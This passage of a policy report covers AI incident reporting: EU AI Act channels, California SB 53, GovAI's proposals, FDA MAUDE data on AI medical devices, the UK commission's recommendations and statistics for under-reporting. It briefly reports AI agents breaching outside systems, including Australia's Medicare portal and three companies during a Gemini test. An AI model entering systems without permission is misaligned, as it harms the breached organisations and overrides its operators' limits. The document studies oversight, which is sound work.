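| Complaint about a general-purpose model (Article 89) | Developers who build products on the model | Investigate the model's provider |
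| Qualified alert (Article 90) | The EU's scientific panel of independent experts | Demand information or evaluate the model |
| Whistleblowing (Article 87) | Employees and others who learn of a breach through their work | Investigate, while the law protects the person from retaliation |
| California's public channel | Any member of the public | Review a suspected critical safety incident |

Most of the EU channels concern breaches of the Act, but a chatbot could give someone dangerous advice without its maker breaking any of the Act's rules. The scientific panel, however, can issue an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU.

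A developer who makes a formal complaint about a model must describe the facts, identify the provisions they think the provider broke and explain why they think so. A small firm could easily supply dates and failed outputs but might need a lawyer for the rest. Most developers will probably complain to the provider instead, so the regulator may never hear of the problem.

The Omnibus makes complaints about some products more useful because the AI Office can now use its powers in response to a complaint before it opens a formal investigation. National authorities can also ask the AI Office to examine a product that the Office supervises, and the Office has four months to say whether it will act.

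Whistleblowers can reveal incidents that a company has decided not to report. The AI Office opened a dedicated channel for them in November 2025, and EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. SB 53 protects a narrower group, employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. An engineer on another team who finds a problem may have less protection under the law, even if their evidence is equally strong.

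California's public reporting channel uses the same definition of a critical safety incident as developers do. The channel could be useful to a researcher or a company whose systems an AI agent has entered, but few ordinary users will witness an event that meets that definition.

### What regulators send back

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the European Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. These questions give other developers a useful list of what to check, but they do not show that either company broke the law.

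By early December 2026, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. A company that breaks the rules for general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The Omnibus describes the later steps for the AI products that the AI Office supervises. The office can make a simple request, which a company may decline, or issue a decision that compels it to answer. A misleading answer can lead to a fine in either case, but an incomplete answer is punishable only if the company was compelled to reply. An assessor should therefore trust a compelled answer somewhat more, especially to be complete.

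Inspectors can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. The office can also order the company to provide access to the AI system and keep relevant data. If the office suspects a breach, it sends the company preliminary findings and explains what it thinks the company should change. The company can respond before the office makes a final decision, in which the office may order a correction within a set period.

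For general-purpose models, the Commission has similar powers to demand documents, evaluate a model and require its provider to reduce a risk or restrict the model. Findings made under such powers can be stronger evidence than the original report, because someone other than the company has examined the product. But an order to correct a fault is not evidence that the correction worked.

Some cases will end without a finding on whether the company broke the rules. A company can offer commitments, and if the AI Office makes them binding, the office can declare that there are no further grounds for action. This may fix the problem sooner. The office must publish its decisions on commitments as well as its findings of non-compliance, so other companies and assessors can at least read what the company promised.

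### Reading companies' reports as evidence

A company can report only the incidents it has detected, so if two companies have the same number of incidents, the one that searches its logs more carefully will report more. Legal reporting deadlines start only when a company becomes aware of an incident, which favours the less careful company. An assessor who receives a count of incidents should therefore ask how the company looked for them.

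High reporting thresholds make a low count even less informative. Suppose that one breakout in 50 injures someone and the law requires a report only when there is an injury. A developer with ten breakouts in a year would have an 82% chance of having nothing to report. A public authority that received no reports could not tell this developer from one with no breakouts.

Companies also have reasons to delay disclosure. Fischer and Presta write that after OpenAI discovered that its agent had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, the company waited a month to tell the government, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after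 *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies their agents had breached. This suggests that legal reporting duties did little to reveal the incidents, although secrecy may be part of the explanation. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the state will publish only an annual summary without company names, starting in 2027. Outside researchers will be able to see whether the number of reported incidents has risen, but not whether one developer accounts for most of them.

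Some information passes between companies without reaching the public. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement among developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. It found the details of how they use the agreement unclear. Such sharing could help one company fix a flaw that another has found, but an outside assessor can't treat the agreement itself as evidence that this happens.

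Regulators can check a company's account against its records, but only if they have the staff and technical skill. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, warn that the EU's most demanding rules rest on companies' own declarations. They urge the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, such as reported test results. Until it does, even detailed company reports may go unverified.

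### GovAI's proposals and the objections

GovAI's brief, published in September 2026, makes seven recommendations for US states and the EU. Most of them address weaknesses that the Hugging Face case exposed.

| Recommendation | Problem it could address |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Serious failures can fall below the threshold because nobody was hurt |
| Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use | Lawyers dispute whether the EU's rules reach a model under test |
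| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases | OpenAI chose to allow an outside investigation, and its scope was limited |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to those responsible for it | A company under attack may not know whose agent is involved |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Investigators may arrive after the company has deleted the logs |
| Test safe harbours for early, candid reports | Companies may fear that a report will be used against them |
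| Require plans for repairs, check them and share the lessons | Other developers may repeat the same mistake |

The proposal on near misses is the most contested. Wei and Heim define a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, accepts that such events can matter for safety but argues that voluntary channels are generally better for reporting them. If a developer's safeguards block thousands of suspicious actions a day, a duty to report every one would make the important cases hard to find.

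However, the delays over Medicare and Gemini are a good reason not to leave all near misses to voluntary reporting. A narrower rule could require a report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission, even if it does no damage. This would cover the Hugging Face breach but not the attempts that safeguards blocked, which companies could report voluntarily or summarise as totals.

Independent investigations and long-term data storage would also cost money. EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly because compliance was more burdensome than they had expected. That concern is weaker for GovAI's proposals, which target a few frontier developers, most of them large companies. Investigating every near miss would still be wasteful, and GovAI would require investigations only for sufficiently serious cases.

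A requirement to preserve data is harder to limit, because nobody knows in advance which logs an investigator will need. Article 73 already requires providers to inform the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect the investigation. The AI Office can also order companies it supervises to keep data, but an order comes too late if the company has already deleted the logs. Keeping everything would mean storing many users' private conversations. A rule could instead require developers to keep detailed records of what their agents do during tests, where there are usually no customers to protect, and to keep other logs for longer only once they suspect an incident.

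The main argument for a safe harbour is that companies fear legal exposure. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed their incidents and may now face formal investigations in the EU, so another developer could conclude that it is safer to say little. The legal risk may be smaller in the United States. Fischer and Presta note that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acted by itself. A detailed report could still help someone suing the company.

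*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests liability protection as one way to make developers less reluctant to disclose. For voluntary schemes, it also proposes that developers pay a kind of bond before joining and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. Broad protection from liability could let a company escape the consequences of carelessness by reporting it promptly. A more limited protection would stop regulators from using the report to punish the company, but leave them free to act on evidence they find elsewhere and to penalise companies that report late. GovAI recommends pilot schemes, which could show whether this kind of protection brings in reports that regulators would not otherwise receive.

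## What reports on AI medical devices have shown

Most laws that make companies report AI incidents are new, but makers of medical devices in the United States have had to report deaths, injuries and dangerous faults for decades. The same rules cover devices that contain AI, such as software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, had authorised 950 AI devices by August 2024. The reports about these devices show what compulsory reporting can reveal about AI products and what it misses.

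### How a report reaches the MAUDE database

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reporting system that regulators built for hardware such as stents and hip implants and later extended to software. Manufacturers, importers and the hospitals that use a device all have a duty to report. A manufacturer must tell the FDA if its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or if it malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. Reportable events can include those caused by user error or by faults in design or labelling.

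A manufacturer usually has 30 days to report, but only five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. A hospital has 10 working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer. The hospital does not have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, so the manufacturer may never hear of one unless a staff member complains. Doctors and patients can also report to the FDA voluntarily.

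The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Each entry includes the type of event (death, injury or malfunction), the date and a written account of what happened. One entry can cover several malfunctions, because the FDA lets some manufacturers report them in grouped summaries. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 552 of 903 AI devices were eligible for these summaries. A count of entries may therefore understate the number of malfunctions.

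### Which products the reports concern

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* that this route does not require independent clinical evidence for every new device. They reviewed 691 AI devices and found only three whose FDA summaries reported patient outcomes such as survival. Evidence about how these devices affect patients therefore has to come largely from their use after release.

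Babic and colleagues studied 823 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2010 and 2023, and the 943 MAUDE reports linked to them. Most of the reports were about three kinds of device.

| Device | Malfunctions | Injuries | Deaths | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bioMérieux's system for identifying microbes in patients' samples | 316 | 3 | 0 | 319 |
| DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor, sold directly to consumers | 231 | 42 | 2 | 275 |
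| HeartFlow's heart test | 94 | 7 | 0 | 101 |
| All others | 216 | 32 | 0 | 248 |
| Total | 857 | 84 | 2 | 943 |

The paper says that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The 98% figure does not fit the paper's breakdown by product code, the FDA's label for each type of device. The four largest codes contain 776 reports, or 82%, and four devices can't account for more than that. The reports are still concentrated in a few products, as the first two in the table account for 63% of the total. Lin and colleagues, who linked devices to reports by their FDA authorisation numbers, found reports for only 36 of their 691 devices.

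Readers cannot use these totals to rank the devices by danger, because nobody knows how often people use each one. Babic and colleagues suggest that the manufacturers with the most reports may simply be more diligent about reporting.

A device with few reports may still have a serious fault. Only two reports concern the WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets hospital staff monitor patients' heart rates remotely, but both describe a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people. No patient came to severe harm in either case, but a similar failure could kill someone.

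Lin and colleagues found reports for 7.1% of the devices authorised before 2021 and 2.0% of later ones. This difference is weak evidence that AI devices are becoming safer, because newer devices have had less time to accumulate reports.

### Missing details

Many of the reports lack basic information, and reports about AI devices lack it more often than others.

| Field | Missing in reports on AI devices | Missing in reports on all devices |
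|---|---|---|
| Location of the event | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

For the second field, Babic and colleagues' detailed counts come to 65% rather than 73%, but either figure is well above the one for all devices. AI may not be the cause of the difference, since two products account for most of the AI reports and the missing details may mostly reflect how those two companies and their customers report.

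Without the date and location, an investigator can't link an event to a software update or to a particular hospital's patients. Manufacturers try to get the missing details. DarioHealth recorded in one report that the user had refused to help it troubleshoot. In another report, the manufacturer had followed up several times without a reply.

### What the written accounts add

Both reports coded as deaths concern DarioHealth's glucose monitor, and neither written account gives a reason to blame it. In November 2018 a woman told the company that her husband had died, and the company later recorded that his death was unrelated to the device. In February 2019 a man reported the death of his wife, who had many health problems, and nothing indicated that the monitor was involved. Under the FDA's rules, a report should carry the death code only if the reporter believes that the device caused or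 may have caused the death. Someone who counted the codes without reading the accounts would therefore think that the monitor was suspected in two deaths.

To blame AI for a death, an investigator must show that the device contributed to it and that the AI was the part at fault. The reports seldom contain enough detail to show either. For example, many reports about bioMérieux's system describe a misidentified microbe, apparently because its library of known microbes was limited. Such a mistake could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment for a life-threatening infection, but Babic and colleagues could not tell from the reports how serious the consequences were or whether AI was responsible.

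Some apparent software failures turn out to be human errors. In January 2019 a patient received a negative result from HeartFlow's test, later developed serious chest pain and needed an urgent heart procedure. HeartFlow investigated and blamed an analyst's mistake rather than the software. One DarioHealth user had used an expired test strip, and another admitted misusing the device.

Babic and colleagues consider "injury" an inaccurate code for the HeartFlow case because the software was not at fault, but the FDA's rules explicitly cover user error. It also matters little to the patient which part of the process failed, so a safety assessor should count the case as a failure of the test in use. The assessor should record the analyst's mistake as the cause, because a better algorithm would not prevent another such mistake.

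An earlier study by Lyell and colleagues (2023), which Babic and colleagues discuss, examined MAUDE reports from 2015 to 2021 to find the sources of problems. It found that user errors and the way people used the devices in practice were particularly likely to cause harm. Most reports concern malfunctions, so an assessor who looked only at malfunctions could miss the problems most likely to hurt patients.

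A small team could read the written accounts in 943 reports, and language models could now do much of the first sorting in larger collections, although Babic and colleagues judged that large-scale analysis of these accounts was not yet feasible. Neither human readers nor language models can recover facts that the reporter left out.

### Failures that are not malfunctions

The FDA's rules work best for devices that either do their job or visibly fail. Babic and colleagues show why this is a problem for the many AI devices that instead estimate a probability. Suppose a device estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. The estimate may still have been sound, since one in five such patients should be healthy. Now suppose the device makes the same estimate for each of 100 patients, and only 30 have the disease. The device is badly wrong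 about the group, but none of the patients' doctors has seen anything that looks like a malfunction.

Other problems also escape the rules. The examples below are hypothetical and mostly come from the same paper.

| Problem | Example | Why nobody may report it |
|---|---|---|
| Concept drift, a change in how patients' characteristics relate to their health | A hospital group uses a triage tool developed in one region on patients in another | Each result looks plausible by itself |
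| Covariate shift, a change in the mix of patients alone | Developers train a glucose monitor on obese younger men, but older, slimmer men use it | Accuracy declines gradually |
| Instability, meaning very different results for similar patients | A skin cancer detector reacts to the contrast between a mole and the skin, so it wrongly flags more harmless moles on pale patients | A doctor would have to compare similar patients |
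| Confusing output | A device gives its result as log odds, which a doctor reads as a probability | The software works as designed |
| Unhelpful advice | Emergency doctors find a triage tool useless and ignore it | Nobody gets hurt |

Log odds are a standard output of some statistical models, but they are easy to misread. A log-odds score of 0.8 means a probability of about 69%, not 80%.

Some of these failures can still lead to a report. If drift causes a device to miss a heart attack, the injury is reportable. But someone first has to suspect the device, and a doctor who sees one missed diagnosis may put it down to bad luck. Finding the pattern requires comparing the device's results with later diagnoses for many patients, broken down by group.

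### Two sets of remedies

Babic and colleagues first propose improvements to the existing system. Every three months, manufacturers would tell the FDA about any significant updates to a device's training data or substantial changes in the conditions of its use. Manufacturers would also check whether similar patients get similar results and how well the device performs for different demographic groups. The FDA would recommend measures and benchmarks after consulting the industry, and would check reports more carefully for missing fields and wrong codes.

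These quarterly reports could reveal failures that no single patient's case would show. But a manufacturer can't report a change it doesn't know about, as Babic and colleagues acknowledge. A hospital is more likely to know that its mix of patients has changed or that a later scan contradicted the device. The quarterly reports would be much more informative if hospitals had to supply that data.

They also want independent investigators to examine deaths and serious injuries before anyone files a report. This would reduce miscoding but could delay urgent warnings. It would be safer to file the report on time, then investigate and correct it, much as the EU's AI Act allows.

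Other remedies would go beyond a database of individual events. The legal scholar Sara Gerke has suggested a label, like the nutrition label on food, that would state how to use the device and which groups of patients its developers trained and tested it on. A doctor in California who read that a device had been tested only on white men in New York would have reason to be careful when using it with other patients. The US health department has finalised a rule requiring similar labels for some predictive tools in health record software.

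A label may prevent some user errors, but it can't show whether a device's performance has declined since the label was written. Babic and colleagues therefore propose combining labels with a continuing exchange in which manufacturers send updates, doctors receive regular training and regulators revise the labels.

In November 2024 the FDA's advisory committee on digital health spent its first meeting on how to oversee generative AI devices throughout their life cycle. Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the US all shifted more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use during 2026. He adds that patients and developers will benefit only if regulators properly enforce and fund the monitoring.

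### Reports and recalls

If MAUDE reports gave a reliable early warning, devices with reports should be more likely to be recalled. In the United States, a recall can mean a repair, a software update or a new label, as well as removal from the market. Lin and colleagues found that companies had recalled 40 of the 691 devices in the study a total of 113 times, and that software problems caused 75% of those recalls. Reasons for the recalls included flipped images that could lead to a misdiagnosis and precautions missing from a label.

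Ren and colleagues looked at 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, half within 458 days of authorisation. The researchers searched for each device in MAUDE and in field safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries. Manufacturers issue these notices to announce corrective action.

| Where the device appeared | Devices | Recalled | Recall rate |
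|---|---|---|---|
| Neither source | 826 | 22 | 2.7% |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 | 16.7% |
| Safety notices only | 25 | 7 | 28.0% |
| Both sources | 16 | 8 | 50.0% |

The recall rate rises steeply down the table, but devices in the last row may differ from the rest in other ways. The researchers therefore used a statistical model to estimate hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 2 means that, at any given time, a device not yet recalled is twice as likely to be recalled as one in the comparison group, after allowing for the other factors in the model. Each estimate has a 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true ratio if the model is right.

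| Factor | Hazard ratio | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Device combines software and hardware | 4.45 | 1.92–10.66 |
| Device appears in safety notices only | 4.28 | 1.01–13.10 |
| Device appears in both sources | 2.77 | 0.87–14.28 |
| Problem with how people used the device | 3.33 | 0.97–10.71 |
| Problem coded "insufficient information" | 3.09 | 0.90–12.87 |
| Information about clinical studies missing | 1.39 | 0.84–3.52 |

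Four of the six intervals include a ratio of 1, which would mean no difference in risk. Ren and colleagues still treat these factors as associated with recall, because they required only an 80% probability that a ratio was above 1. With 43 recalls and more than 30 factors to examine, wide intervals were unavoidable.

The uncertainty intervals are even wider in predictions for a particular device. For a typical radiology device with no clinical study and a usage problem mentioned only in safety notices, the model's estimated chance of a recall within a year is 49%, with an interval from 10% to 98%, which is too wide for a hospital to base a decision on.

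Appearing only in MAUDE seems to add little information about a device's risk of recall. Once the model accounts for the type of problem, the paper's one-year recall probabilities imply a hazard ratio of about 1 for these devices compared with devices in neither source. The content of a report may therefore be more informative than its existence.

Safety notices seem to predict recalls more strongly, but both are announcements of corrective action. A manufacturer that finds a fault might issue a notice in Europe and a recall in the United States as part of the same response, in which case the notice would not have given an early warning. MAUDE reports are less directly tied to recalls, but the study recorded whether a device had any report up to August 2024, so some reports may have been filed after a recall and because of it. Widely used devices may also have both more reports and more recalls.

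The first row of the recall table is the most useful for judging what a lack of reports means. Devices that appeared in neither MAUDE nor the safety notices had a low recall rate, but there were so many of them that they account for 22 of the 43 recalls, about half. Another seven recalled devices appeared only in safety notices, so 29 of the recalled devices, or 67%, had no matching MAUDE report.

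Ren and colleagues matched reports by manufacturer and device name, so they could have missed some with misspelt or shortened names. Lin and colleagues avoided that problem by using authorisation numbers, and still found no report for 26 of their 40 recalled devices (65%). The two studies are not independent, because they cover many of the same devices, but their agreement suggests that poor matching is not the main reason recalled devices lack reports. Companies may find faults through their own tests, or through complaints about problems too minor to require a report. Whatever the reason, an assessor can't treat an absence of MAUDE reports as evidence that a device needs no correction.

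Evidence from before release may help identify devices that need closer attention. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. For a typical device that appears in neither source, the model's estimates of recall within a year are much closer, at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and their intervals overlap heavily.

### The UK commission's recommendations

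Britain's Yellow Card scheme collects reports on medicines and devices. *Report a problem with a medicine or medical device* (2014), a government page for the public, invites anyone to report a wrong diagnosis that happened because of a device. This suits AI better than asking for malfunctions, because the reporter does not have to decide whether the device malfunctioned. However, many clinicians do not know the scheme covers AI devices, according to *AI in healthcare*, an article by the law firm Browne Jacobson.

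Manufacturers in Great Britain have had additional duties since June 2025. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), requires them to plan their monitoring and to report and investigate serious incidents. It also requires them to report significant increases in lesser incidents that do not need individual reports. These reports could reveal a gradual decline in a device's performance that no single incident would show, if someone notices and records the incidents.

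In September 2025 the MHRA set up an independent commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare. Responses to its call for evidence described under-reporting, a familiar problem with drug reactions too, as well as inconsistent reports, according to HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) and HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describe those on monitoring and reporting:

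- continuous monitoring of AI devices in real use, with more regular reports on their performance
- a process for manufacturers to report declining performance and emerging risks
- a better Yellow Card scheme and more sharing of information
- a way for the public to look up safety information about a specific device, including adverse incidents
- stronger enforcement, including fines for manufacturers that break the rules.

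The first two recommendations address MAUDE's main weakness, because a manufacturer could report a device's loss of accuracy before anyone was hurt. They resemble the quarterly reports that Babic and colleagues propose, and they also depend on data from hospitals. The commission also wants contracts to specify what the manufacturer and the healthcare provider will each do to control risks. Those contracts would be a natural place to settle who supplies the data.

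A public search tool would help patients and hospitals find known problems, but its report counts could mislead them. For MAUDE, such a tool would list 275 reports for DarioHealth's glucose monitor and two for the platform that failed to send emergency alerts. The UK tool should therefore show how widely people use each device, or at least warn users not to rank devices by number of reports.

The commission also recommends staged authorisation, which the MHRA compares to learner drivers' "L-plates". Hospitals would use a new model under close supervision until it proved safe enough for wider use. During this stage, supervisors could count every use and check every result, so the regulator would receive error rates as well as reports.

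Some AI products would remain outside the system. HTN reports that the MHRA does not regulate AI scribes as medical devices if they only transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. American doctors have reported wrong doses and invented diagnoses in AI scribes' notes. Such errors could harm patients without the manufacturer having to report the harm.

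The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations on 6 October 2026, as MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) records. The MHRA opened applications for a new phase of its AI Airlock, a programme in which developers and regulators test new approaches together. This phase will focus on monitoring devices after release, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the MHRA promised draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes to AI devices over time.

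These commitments will produce useful evidence only if hospitals can carry out the monitoring. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, which is the commission's research partner, called the health service's capacity, skills and systems "the real test".

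## How to estimate harm from incomplete reports

Most recalled AI devices had no matching MAUDE report, so any estimate of how often a product causes harm has to account for unsent reports. Drug researchers have measured underreporting for decades, and statisticians have worked out what analysts can still conclude when reports are missing.

### How much goes unreported

To measure under-reporting, researchers need a second, more thorough count of the same harms. For example, they might go through the records of every patient on a ward, list the drug reactions they find and check how many had reached the official reporting system. The systematic review *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) covered 37 studies from 12 countries that made such comparisons. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had gone unreported.

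Multiplying every count by 17, on the assumption that one harm in 17 leads to a report, could give a very inaccurate estimate, because the share of harms that went unreported ranged from 82% to 98% in the middle half of the studies. Thirty reports represent about 170 harms if 82% go unreported, and 1,500 if 98% do.

Serious harms are not always more likely to be reported. In general practice, the median share of reactions that went unreported fell from 95% for all reactions to 80% for the more serious ones, but in hospitals it stayed at 95% even for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. The national monitoring programme received reports of 4% of the country's 674 cases over six years. By contrast, staff at one Australian hospital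 filed reports for 72% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs.

Reports can go missing at several stages. US inspectors asked about 266 patient harm events and found that hospitals had missed about half of them, according to Fierce Healthcare. The hospitals had captured 94 (35%), and the inspectors could not tell what had happened to another 16%, so the true capture rate lies between 35% and 51%. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside body, and the hospitals reported five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. They also voluntarily reported seven of the other 79. Outside bodies therefore received reports of 12 of the 266 events, or 4.5%.

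Reporting rates can also change much faster than harm does. In *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues (2026) divided the number of drug reaction reports by the number of patients with prescriptions. The rate rose from 5.6 per 10,000 patients in 2017 to 12.3 in 2018, while the rate for serious reactions stayed at about 3. The most likely cause is an EU rule that made companies forward non-serious reports to the European database from November 2017. Dubrall and colleagues also say that most older estimates of under-reporting are probably out of date, and the 94% figure is 20 years old.

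For AI products, it is unclear even whether the share of incidents that get reported is rising or falling. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, describes two opposing effects on the AI Incident Database. Public interest in AI brings in more reports, but journalists may cover fewer individual incidents as AI becomes routine. According to the paper, the loss of coverage probably has the larger effect. If so, the number of reported incidents could stay level while harm increased.

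### Why people do not report

*Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 studies. In ten, patients did not recognise a reaction, did not know they could report it, or did not know what a report required. In six, patients assumed that only safe drugs reach the market or that doctors already know about the serious side effects. Patients in six studies thought reporting took too much time, or they kept putting it off. Some patients thought reporting was their doctor's job, and others had reported before and heard nothing back.

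Better-educated people were more likely to report in all three studies that found a link with education. Two studies found that men were more inclined to report than women, and one found the same for people with higher incomes. The evidence on age was contradictory. None of the 13 studies described the people who declined to take part, and only 6% of those invited to the largest study responded, so the research on why people don't report is also incomplete.

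In one survey that Aung and colleagues cite, 76% of doctors said they would not report a reaction because it was already well known, 71% because it was trivial and 66% because they were unsure of the cause. Reports of a hazard may therefore become rarer once it is well known, even if the harm continues. If an AI company publicises a fault, complaints could rise and then fall even though the company hasn't fixed it.

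### Comparing the mix of complaints

Drug regulators often have no reliable count of how many people take a drug. Without one, they can still compare the kinds of problems that people report. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the share of a product's reports that concern a particular problem, divided by the same share for comparable products.

| | Reports of medication errors | All reports | Share |
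|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 40 | 200 | 20% |
| Comparable products | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Product A after publicity about its formatting | 40 | 400 | 10% |

Before the publicity, medication errors make up 20% of product A's reports and 5% of reports about similar products, a ratio of 4. The formula in *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 5.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

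Then a popular post mocks product A's untidy formatting, and 200 users send complaints about the formatting. The number of medication errors has not changed, but their share of A's reports drops to 10% and the ratio to 2. Under a common rule, which *Safety Evaluation of the Combination with Dexrazoxane and Anthracyclines* attributes to the MHRA, a pattern counts as a signal if there are at least three cases, the ratio is at least 2 and chi-squared, a standard test for chance, is at least 4. Product A still qualifies, but one more complaint about formatting would take the ratio below 2 and cancel the signal.

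Publicity can also create a signal. If the popular post had been about wrong doses, users would have looked harder for medication errors and reported more of those they found. Analysts call this stimulated reporting, a rise in reports caused by publicity or a new duty to report rather than by more harm. Plotting the medication reports separately by week would help detect it, because a jump in the week of the post would point to publicity.

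Another problem, called masking, occurs when one comparison product has so many reports of a harm that it can hide a signal for the product being studied. Suppose a comparison product has a well-known fault and adds 500 reports to the pool, 200 of them about medication errors. The comparison share rises from 5% to 16.7%, and product A's ratio falls from 4 to 1.2. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* addresses a similar risk. One drug supplied 51% of the reports in its comparison group, so the researchers repeated the analysis with a much broader group. They note that serious masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects rarely reported events. A collection of reports about AI products would probably be smaller, and one chatbot could easily dominate it.

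The ratio also can't detect a product that is worse than its competitors by the same factor in every respect. If product A made twice as many errors of every kind, the mix of complaints would stay the same and every ratio would be 1. According to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, such ratios can't establish a cause, a rate of harm or a ranking of products by risk, although usage data or known background rates can support stronger conclusions. Many published studies overstate what their ratios show.

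### Groups that send more than their share

A company that knows who uses its product can more usefully ask whether some group of users suffers more harm than others. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows how far a company can answer this from reports when it doesn't know the reporting rate.

Suppose that a group makes up 20% of users but sends 35% of reports. The group is over-represented by a factor of 1.75, so each member sends, on average, 1.75 times as many reports as a typical user. The number of reports per person depends on two things:

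reports per person = harms per person × reports per harm

Dividing the group's figures by those for all users gives:

over-representation = relative risk × relative reports per harm

Relative risk here means the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate for all users. If the group is over-represented in the reports by a factor of at least β, and its members send at most b times as many reports per harm as the average, its relative risk is at least β/b. For example, if β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, the relative risk is at least 1.4.

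If 100,000 users suffer 10,000 harms and send 1,000 reports, they send one report for every ten harms. If a group of 20,000 of these users sends 350 of the reports, at a rate of 1.25 reports for every ten harms, the group has suffered 2,800 harms. That is 14 harms per 100 members, compared with 10 per 100 users overall.

The method requires only a limit on how far the group's reports per harm can exceed the average. The analyst doesn't need to know the reporting rate itself, because if every group's rate fell by half, each group's share of the reports would stay the same.

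Reports per harm include mistaken reports, which can hide a difference between groups. In the earlier example of product A, with 100 harmed users out of 100,000, about 10 of the 15 reports were mistaken. If mistaken reports are equally common in every group, a group with 2.5 times the average risk would send only 1.5 times the average number of reports per user. An analyst who assumed that b was 1 would then correctly conclude that the relative risk was at least 1.5, though it was actually 2.5.

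### Checking after every report

A safety team wants to know about a harmed group as soon as possible, so it will check the data repeatedly. Repeating an ordinary statistical test would eventually produce a false alarm by chance, as with the daily checks of Reddit posts.

One of the tests that Dai and colleagues use avoids this by treating the evidence as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and, before each report arrives, bets that it will come from the group. The odds are such that the gambler breaks even on average if the group sends exactly β times its share of reports, and loses on average if it sends less. If the group sends no more than β times its share, the gambler's chance of reaching £100 is at most 1 in 100, however long the game lasts. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the group sends more than that, and the team can check the fortune as often as it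 likes.

Suppose the group makes up 10% of users and β is 2, so the bookmaker sets the odds as if 20% of reports came from the group. With a moderate stake, the gambler's money grows by 40% when a report comes from the group and shrinks by 10% when it doesn't. If the group sends exactly 20% of reports, these gains and losses cancel out on average. If it sends half of all reports, the money grows by about 12% per report. The test adjusts the stake using only the reports it has already received.

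With many groups, the team runs a separate bet for each and raises the target. Each gambler has to reach £290 to keep the overall chance of a false alarm across 29 groups at 10%. In the example, that would take about 50 reports. The extra groups add little delay, because money that grows by a percentage passes £290 not long after it passes £10.

### Results for vaccines and mortgages

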